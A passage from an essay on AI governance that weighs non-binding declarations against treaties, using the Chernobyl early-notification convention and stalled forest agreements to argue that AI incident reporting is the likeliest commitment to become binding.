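Both proposals are strongest on measurement, where the Gujarat experiment suggests that good design can make a large difference. But the testing is still unreliable. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. An independent expert could therefore follow an agreed method correctly and still miss the danger.

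Neither plan yet has a penalty or a deterrent to staying out, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 includes both, an advantage over the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, so either government could weaken the compact until it required only what they were already doing.

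### Declarations as a step towards treaties

Defenders of soft law reasonably argue that declarations are useful even without penalties. Governments rarely agree to binding rules on a new subject at once, and declarations let them settle on terms, get to know one another's experts and try out procedures at little risk. Much of the preparatory work is then done by the time they are ready for a treaty. The Paris Call, for instance, explicitly builds on the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process.

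Rules on reporting nuclear accidents became binding only after Chernobyl. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a country should report after a release of radioactive material that might cross its borders. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Governments then used the guidelines to draft a binding convention on early notification, which took effect that October. The convention made reporting compulsory for accidents at civilian reactors, among other facilities, but left it optional for accidents involving nuclear weapons.

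More than three decades of declarations on forests have not produced a global treaty to stop deforestation. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, some governments wanted a forest treaty, but they could agree only on non-binding principles. Several declarations have followed, including the one in Glasgow.

Both cases had shared terms and regular meetings, so these cannot explain the different outcomes. Two other differences probably mattered more. Reporting an accident causes a government some embarrassment, whereas protecting a forest can mean permanently giving up farmland, timber and mining revenue. Chernobyl also frightened many governments at once, and no single deforestation event has done that.

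If AI follows the same pattern, a duty to report serious incidents is the most likely part of these declarations to become binding. It would require fairly little sacrifice, the Paris Call and both November proposals point towards it, and a bad enough accident could make it urgent. A binding limit on model capabilities looks more like the forest treaty, because the countries with the most advanced AI would have to give up the most.
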